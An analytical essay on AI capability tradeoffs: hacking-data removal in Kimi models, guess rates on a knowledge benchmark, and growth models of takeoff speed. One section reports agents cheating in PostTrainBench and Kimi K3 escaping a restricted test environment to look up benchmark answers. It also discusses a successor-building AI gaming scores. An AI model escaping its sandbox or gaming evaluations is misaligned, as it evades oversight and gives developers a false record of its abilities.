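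The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint test by the British and American governments' AI institutes, in which Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking tasks. The model helped with the tasks without objection, so refusals do not seem to be the cause. The article suggests that the gap may instead come from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If the other model refuses to write exploits, its outputs contain few exploits to learn from.

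The comparison between the two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro covers only hacking, so it does not show whether removing the security data made the model worse at anything else. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. Any loss in general coding therefore did not leave it far behind a leading model. But some of the test's tasks involve security, and the version with the security data might have scored higher.

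### Blocking a skill at release

Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Its announcement describes them as the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. If Fable scores lower than Mythos on a hacking test, the difference comes from the safeguards, because both have the same abilities.

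Moonshot could not rely on safeguards of this kind, because it planned to let anyone download the model. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), a developer is less able to restrict or monitor a model once its files are widely available. Users can also remove safeguards by training the model further. Leaving out the relevant training data is harder to undo, but it withholds the skill from everyone, including people who would use it to protect their own software.

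Blocking can also affect tests unrelated to safety. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge, lists one result for Claude Fable 5 with an "Opus 4.8 Fallback". Apparently, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered when a safeguard stopped Fable 5 from doing so. If so, the score measures the combined system that customers use, not Fable 5 alone.

### Guessing and knowing

The same knowledge test suggests a tradeoff between knowing many facts and admitting ignorance. It covers subjects such as law, health and software engineering, and a model may decline to answer a question. Artificial Analysis calculates the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly. The firm calls this the hallucination rate, though "guess rate" is simpler. In autumn 2026 the guess rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini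 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The guess rate does not show how many questions a model got right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also gives a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If a is the share of right answers, g the guess rate and N the net score, all written as fractions, then

N = a − g × (1 − a), so a = (N + g) / (1 + g).

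For Gemini 4 Carbon, N is 0.54 and g is 0.11, so a is 0.65/1.11, or about 59%. The third-highest net score was 46, and Gemini 4 Argon was not in the top three, so its accuracy was at most about 48%. The table gives rounded results for these models and for Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy on the list.

| Model | Guess rate | Right | Wrong | Declined or only partly right | Net score |
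|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | at most 48% | under 4% | about 50% or more | at most 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

The models that guessed less were also less accurate, but guessing raises accuracy by itself because some guesses are right. Suppose a model has a 100% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly, a 60% chance on each of another 30, and a 10% chance on each of the last 20. If it answers only the first group, it gets 50 right and none wrong. If it also answers the second group, it gets an average of 68 right and 12 wrong. If it answers all 100, it gets an average of 70 right and 30 wrong. Guessing therefore raises accuracy from 50% to 70% with no change in the model's knowledge.

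Luck could explain the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5. Carbon would have matched Opus's accuracy if it had answered every question in the fifth column and got about 18% right. Gemini 4 Argon would have needed to get at least 35% right, so it probably either had less factual knowledge or declined many questions it had a good chance of answering correctly. Requiring every model to answer every question would give a fairer comparison of their factual knowledge.

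Whenever a model with fixed knowledge is unsure, it must trade giving more right answers against giving fewer wrong ones. Learning more facts improves both, and so does getting better at judging which answers are likely to be right. In the example, a model that could not tell the 60% questions from the 10% questions would have to answer all 50 of them or none. Its best net score would be 50, compared with 56 for a model that could tell them apart.

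Models have become better both at answering correctly and at avoiding wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models of November 2025 gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones, so none can have answered much more than half the questions correctly. Less than a year later, Gemini 4 Carbon got 59% right and only 5% wrong, even though the firm had since removed questions that had become too easy.

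A company's place on the curve can also change. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led on net score because it guessed less than its competitors, while models from OpenAI and xAI did well mainly because they had higher accuracy. A year later, Claude models had the highest accuracy and guessed much more than Google's models did.

A model with little knowledge can also easily achieve a low guess rate by declining to answer nearly every question that is difficult for it. An earlier version of the ranking put a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, first with a rate of 1%.

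How much a model guesses depends partly on what its developer rewards. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses c points, and declining earns nothing. A model with a chance p of being right gains on average by answering if

p − c × (1 − p) > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c).

If there is no penalty for wrong answers, the model should always guess. If the penalty, c, is 1, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%, and if c is 4, only when that chance is above 80%. In the example, the same model would get 70, 68 or 50 questions right under these three penalties.

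### What developers do not publish

Most evidence from released models lacks a controlled comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro differs from Kimi K3 in the amount of training, the tasks and the data, so a change in its scores can't be attributed to any one of them. Moonshot's comparison with and without security data is a rare exception, though the company designed and ran the test itself.

Developers also choose which results to announce. Moonshot's announcement shows results on 14 tests, mostly of coding, science and office work. Suppose an update improves 80 of a model's 100 skills and damages the other 20. If the developer picked 14 skills at random to report, the chance of missing all the damaged ones would be only about 3%. If it picked the 14 most flattering results, no damaged skill would appear. A list of improvements is therefore weak evidence that nothing got worse, unless the developer chose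 the tests before seeing the results.

O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. An outsider who finds a gap in one of these models' capabilities may therefore be unable to tell whether the developer neglected the capability or removed it deliberately.

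### When an AI chooses the targets

People at AI companies now decide which skills matter, often with customers in mind. An AI that took over development would make many of the smaller decisions, such as which data to keep and which tasks to practise. Moonshot describes a small example: Kimi K3.1 Pro built a simulation of a walking human and the system for training and testing it. After 167 rounds of work, the simulated person could walk for 11.2 seconds instead of collapsing almost at once. When adjusting the rewards failed to improve the arm movements, the model investigated how the simulator behaved. It decided how to reward the walker, though presumably people had chosen walking as the goal.

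The capability profile of an AI's successor would depend on how people, or another AI, scored the work. Suppose an hour of effort adds 2 points to a coding score or half a point to a writing score, and the AI's reward is the sum of the two. The AI should spend every hour on coding until coding gains fall to half a point an hour. If nobody scores writing, it has no reason to work on writing. An AI rewarded for building better AI researchers would concentrate on programming, mathematics and designing experiments, and improve other skills only if they helped with research.

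An AI developing its successor might also cheat to raise the successor's score, as some agents did in PostTrainBench. Constantin reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from a restricted test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Cheating like this would give the AI developer a misleading record of its successor's strengths, which could lead it to neglect skills that need work.

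An AI's reward could also fail to reflect the restrictions people want. Moonshot left out security data, deliberately accepting a lower score on its hacking test. An AI rewarded only for high scores would have kept that data, unless people had forbidden it or made the reward depend on limiting dangerous skills.

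## What tradeoffs do to models of takeoff speed

The speed of a takeoff would depend on how much each improvement in an AI's research ability helps with the next one. Economists and computer scientists have modeled this feedback with equations, usually without a term for skills the system loses as it improves. Adding one shows which tradeoffs would only delay a takeoff and which could stop it.

### A growth model with repairs

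A common model is

dA/dt = k × A^m,

where A is research ability, dA/dt is how fast it is growing, and k sets the overall pace. As Toby Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the exponent m determines the shape of the growth. If m is 1, ability grows exponentially, and every doubling takes equally long. If m is below 1, ability keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last. If m is above 1, the doublings speed up so much that the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to do this, but the equation could fit well until the system neared some limit.

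Suppose a self-improving system spends a constant 30% of its effort on finding and repairing skills that its own changes damaged. If progress is proportional to effort, k falls by 30% and m stays the same. A system that would have gained 20% per generation gains 14%, and doubles its ability in about 5.3 generations instead of 3.8. The table shows the effect for other values of m when ability starts at 1 and k is 1 per year without repairs.

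| m | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Years to a 1,000-fold increase, no repairs | Years with 30% of effort on repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 61 | 87 |
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 10.0 | 14.2 |
| 1 | the same | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 3.7 | 5.3 |

The repairs make each wait 43% longer, whatever m is. When m is 1.2, the equation reaches infinity after about 7.1 years instead of 5. Repairs that lengthen every wait by the same proportion therefore delay a runaway but do not prevent it.

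A burden that grows with ability is more serious because it lowers m. Several recent models of AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The number β is above 0, because later ideas are harder to find. Ord describes how Tom Davidson and colleagues adapt this to AI. They let A stand for how efficiently AI researchers use computing power, so with a fixed stock of chips, labour is proportional to A. The exponent on A then becomes m = 1 + λ − β. With illustrative values of 0.6 for λ and 0.4 for β, m is 1.2.

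Now suppose the share of effort left after repairs falls by 30% every time A doubles. Then m drops to about 0.89, and the runaway becomes a climb that gradually slows. If the share falls by less than about 21% per doubling, m stays above 1. So the repair burden has to grow very fast to prevent a runaway here. At 21% per doubling, repairs would take up about 90% of all effort by the time research ability had risen 1,000-fold.

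Even then, progress might not be slow. At the same k, a 1,000-fold increase takes less than three times as long when m is 0.9 as when it is 1.2. The gap is wider for a million-fold increase, which takes about 30 years when m is 0.9 and 4.7 years when it is 1.2.

Damage can also subtract directly from ability. Ord considers growth with a damping term, which could represent a system straining under its own size or complexity. A simple version is

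dA/dt = k × A − c × A².

Growth stops when A reaches k/c. If k is 0.2 and c is 0.002, ability levels off at 100 times its starting level. A better training method that halved c would double this limit, much as a larger R moves a tradeoff curve outwards.

The training experiments suggest that repairing lost skills is more likely to take a small, steady amount of work than a rapidly growing amount. A little replay prevented most forgetting in Bethune and colleagues' models, and larger models forgot less. But those models were small, and the experiments did not follow one model through many generations. Developers could settle the question by recording what share of their research goes into repairing lost skills and whether that share is rising.

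### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats this as a question about returns on investment, meaning how much a mind gains by using its improvements to improve itself further. He illustrates it with the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, and sustains itself if each leads to more than one.

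Yudkowsky makes a case for each of three outcomes. In the "fizzle", most problems require exponentially more work for each equal step in performance, so an AI that invests w units of work gains only log w. Investing 1,000 units gains about 6.908, and reinvesting that gain raises the total gain to only about 6.915. In the "combustion", AI joins a world economy that already grows roughly exponentially, and gradually raises its growth rate. In the "explosion", returns are far above the threshold. Yudkowsky defends this outcome partly by pointing to human evolution, where later large gains in ability did not need exponentially more time than earlier ones. He adds that an AI could reinvest its discoveries in a larger or faster brain, which people have never been able to do.

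A constant loss can have a larger effect in the reactor picture than in the growth equation. Suppose each unit of improvement leads to 1.2 units in the next round, but tradeoffs cancel 30% of them. The multiplier falls to 0.84, and the process dies out after producing a total of only 6.25 units, including the initial one. A process with a multiplier far above 1 would keep growing despite the same loss. Yudkowsky gives a multiplier of about 2.3 for a nuclear explosion, which a 30% loss would reduce to about 1.6.

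The two models differ because a neutron can cause only one fission, while ability in the growth equation contributes to research in every later round. A better training method also stays in use, so the growth equation seems closer to AI research. The reactor model is the better guide if each advance makes only a few new discoveries possible and researchers quickly make them all.

Yudkowsky also points out that a rational agent looks for ways around an obstacle, whereas the uranium in a reactor does nothing to counter a rod that absorbs neutrons. An AI facing a tradeoff would choose the improvements that damaged it least, or try to improve the training method that caused the damage. The average loss from past changes may therefore overstate the loss from the changes it would choose.

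### The length of each round

Fermi's reactor had a multiplier of only 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Output grew this slowly because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. Without that delay, output would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same multiplier.

Ord calls the equivalent delay in AI the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. He argues that the usual equations hide its importance because they treat improvement as continuous. In reality, an AI has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can help. If each round takes at least some fixed minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Ability therefore cannot reach infinity by that date, however much each round adds, but it can still grow faster than any exponential.

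Ord illustrates a true runaway with Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, in which AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next half a year, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Testing and repairing skills could change this result. Suppose every generation also needs one month of testing that faster computers cannot shorten, perhaps because people have to use the model for a while to notice what it has lost. Ten doublings then take about 58 months instead of 48, and each later one takes just over a month. The runaway becomes exponential growth, though speed still doubles 11 or 12 times a year. If the tests instead run on the same ever-faster computers, the first takes one month and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so testing adds only two months in total.

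Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined a similar process in a 2025 report on whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion through better software, without new chips. As Ord recounts, they considered systems that make each successor slightly faster to train and run, so the generation time keeps falling. They did not suggest this could continue forever.

More efficient training lets a fixed stock of chips train a larger network, so skills do not have to compete for a fixed capacity. Under Longpre and colleagues' scaling law, for example, a 3.84-fold gain in training efficiency would let the same chips train a network on four times as many languages without making it worse at the original ones.

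But some of those gains may depend on having more chips. In a hypothetical example from Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), a new network design saves 10% on a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Such ideas have looked better over the years partly because training runs have grown, and they would help less if runs stopped growing. Davidson accepts that this counts against a software explosion but expects the effect to be small. He guesses that companies measure progress in algorithms every few months, which leaves little time for growing compute to inflate the figures.

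Ord expects generation times to reach a floor. The loops that improve AI take decades for new chip-making technology, months for pretraining, and seconds for the software around a model. The quickest loops also avoid forgetting because they don't change the model's parameters, but Ord thinks they would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed. He considers it plausible that progress would start as an exponential at human speed, accelerate as AI took over the work, settle into a much faster exponential, and then level off. He adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, because it would fit a decade of progress into each year.

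### Which skills AI research needs

These models treat research ability as one number, so they leave out which skills go into it. If AI research needs only a few skills, such as programming, mathematics and designing experiments, a system's self-improvement could still accelerate while its other skills decline. If research needs many skills that cannot replace each other, the weakest one limits how fast the system can improve.

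Suppose an AI system spends four weeks of a research project programming and four weeks deciding what to test. A change that makes it program ten times as fast cuts the total from 8 weeks to 4.4. If the same change also makes the system much worse at writing poetry, the project still takes 4.4 weeks. But if it makes the system half as fast at deciding what to test, the project takes 8.4 weeks, slightly longer than before the change.

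One skill can partly substitute for another. Once programming takes little effort, a system with poor judgement could test ten ideas instead of carefully choosing one, but only while it has enough computing power to run ten experiments.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow for a fast takeoff. AI agents are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's prediction error, but people don't always find a model with lower error more productive to use. In his view, the best researchers make many ideas work together. He recalls that AutoML, an earlier effort to automate the search for better network designs, attracted immense enthusiasm while he was a doctoral student but never changed his job.

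Lambert also expects diminishing returns from adding agents. He writes that a researcher gains a lot from directing three or four, but that few people could think of 300 tasks for agents every day. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that does not speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If AI makes 90% of the work 100 times faster, the whole job becomes only about 9.2 times faster, and speeding up that 90% even more could never make the whole job more than 10 times faster.

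He calls the result "lossy self-improvement". Models become central to building their successors, but friction grows as developers add agents and computing power, and he expects progress to look more linear than exponential. His warning about "cooking the model in out-of-domain tasks" describes a tradeoff in which training on target tasks damages other skills. This slows self-improvement if research depends on those skills. It can also slow it indirectly, because companies pay for research by selling general models, and customers may not want a model that has become worse at their work.

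Early reports from AI companies suggest that research has sped up less than programming. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, collected these reports in July. Anthropic said that its Mythos model had increased the lines of code its staff merged eightfold, while estimates of the overall gain in productivity were about fourfold in one survey and twofold in another. The surveys rely on people's impressions, and METR warns that code output is hard to translate into research progress. Still, one would expect this pattern if other parts of the work were limiting the gains from faster programming. In an earlier note on attempts to train a small language model as quickly as possible, METR also left open how a speed-up in pretraining would combine with the rest of AI research.

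A different note from METR in July 2026 summarises *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by nine economists, two of whom wrote the note. It lists several reasons an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments. It also lists capabilities specific to algorithms or research, which probably means AI could get much better at some parts of the work than at others. The two economists did not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They thought the least certain link in the loop was how much algorithmic progress speeds up when models improve.

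Ord shows how a system could make rapid, accelerating progress on a narrow measure without doing so on a broad one. He writes that unlimited computing efficiency would solve many problems but might not make a system good at work whose quality no program can score. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A system could therefore improve rapidly in programming and mathematics while remaining below human level in other areas.

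Progress has already been uneven in this way. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of AI progress had accelerated around the time that reasoning models appeared. The exception was based on WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Scores on the test kept rising at their old rate, so training for other conditions seems to have forgone faster progress on WeirdML without making models worse at it.

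A lopsided system might also correct its weaknesses later. If it became much better at AI research, it could use that ability to find more efficient ways to train the skills it had neglected. This would be hardest for skills that are difficult to score, because it would be hard to measure whether a new training method had worked.

### Dividing the work among specialists

Self-improvement can be spread across many systems instead of taking place inside one network. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler proposed that AI development would become a collection of services, each doing a limited job such as writing code, choosing training data or testing a model. The collection could keep improving and develop new services on demand. On this view, it could eventually do any job without containing a single general agent that rewrites itself.

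*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) builds specialisation into an economic model. Joshua Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with narrower goals, on the old economic argument that dividing labour makes each worker better at a task. He then considers an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips. It would build specialists in research but not in gaining power over others, because a power specialist would want resources for its own purposes and be strong enough to take them, leaving none for paper clips. The original AI would face the same problem in controlling its creation that people face in controlling an AI.

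In Gans's model, a self-improving AI leaves out one ability because it expects that a specialist with that ability would threaten it. This result depends on research specialists not becoming powerful themselves, which is doubtful, since Kimi K3.1 Pro became much better at hacking even after its developer removed the security data from its later training. Gans also leaves open whether an AI could improve as one integrated system that kept its original goal, in which case it would have no reason to limit its own improvement.

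Dividing the work prevents forgetting between specialists, because training one network does not change the parameters of another. In the earlier example, one system could become ten times as fast at programming while a separate system kept its judgement. The project would then take 4.4 weeks instead of 8.4, plus any time lost passing work between them.

Dividing the work among specialists prevents training in one skill from damaging another, but the specialists still compete for chips, data and attention, so developers have to decide how to share these out. The specialists also lose some of the benefit of learning related tasks together, as separate language networks do in Longpre and colleagues' formula. If research needs both programming and judgement, the slower specialist still limits the whole collection.

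### The pretraining-loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published each model's pretraining loss, which is its error in predicting unseen text before any later training. The figures show how fast the models' general ability to predict text has been improving. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other techniques in modern AI merely harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining. His view resembles the "deep" explanation of the general factor, in which one underlying ability supports many skills.

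overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from about 40% for GPT-4 to about 47% for the newer model. The newer model would assign a typical 100-token passage about three million times the probability that GPT-4 would.

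Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

This ratio is so high partly because the earlier decline was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from training after pretraining, especially in reasoning. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation for the sudden fall that doesn't depend on AI doing the research. OpenAI may have been unable to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two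 years of ordinary research at once.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of general capability show no matching break in the trend. METR researchers suggest that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Over a longer period, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* finds one roughly twofold speed-up for OpenAI in 2024 and another for Anthropic in late 2025, with steady progress before and after each. Reasoning training might explain both if Anthropic adopted it on a large scale later than OpenAI. If so, the speed-ups would not be evidence that each generation of AI is accelerating the next.

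The loss also doesn't capture what a model learns after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this objection when he published his company's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A Chinese report by 凤凰网科技, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

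In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), Ivanov measured this gap in 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He estimates that capability at a given pretraining loss rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the rate at which the best open models improved overall. So about half of the progress would have continued even if pretraining had not improved.

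The falling loss shows that developers are still moving the tradeoff curve outwards, at least for predicting code. If present systems were close to a permanent limit on prediction, their loss should have been levelling off. Better methods seem to be responsible for much of the improvement. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than people often assume.

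But a falling average loss can hide a decline in a particular skill. If one kind of text makes up 0.1% of a test set and the model's loss on it rises by 1, the average rises by only 0.001, which is less than 1% of the yearly improvement since February. OpenAI's test set also comes entirely from its own code, so it doesn't directly measure skill at poetry, law or conversation.

Ivanov's data help with this last problem. He measured the losses of open models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, and found strong correlations between the three. If learning to predict code had made models much worse at predicting everything else, the correlations should have been weaker. But general progress could hide a tradeoff here, as it could with benchmark scores. The correlations were also weaker between some individual sets of text.

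The loss record also cannot show damage from fine-tuning or alignment, because it stops before those stages begin. A base model may predict everything better than its predecessor and still lose some of those skills before release.

The sevenfold acceleration doesn't determine the exponent m either, because the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose standard ratings have risen roughly in a straight line while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Nobody knows how much research ability a fall of 0.1 in loss adds. Human effort and computing power were also growing over the same period.

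Developers could learn more about tradeoffs by training successive models with the same amount of computing power and publishing each model's loss on many kinds of text. If tradeoffs were limiting progress, the loss on some kinds would start to rise as the loss on others fell. Repeating the comparison with tests of skill after alignment would show whether any new declines in skill appeared in later training.
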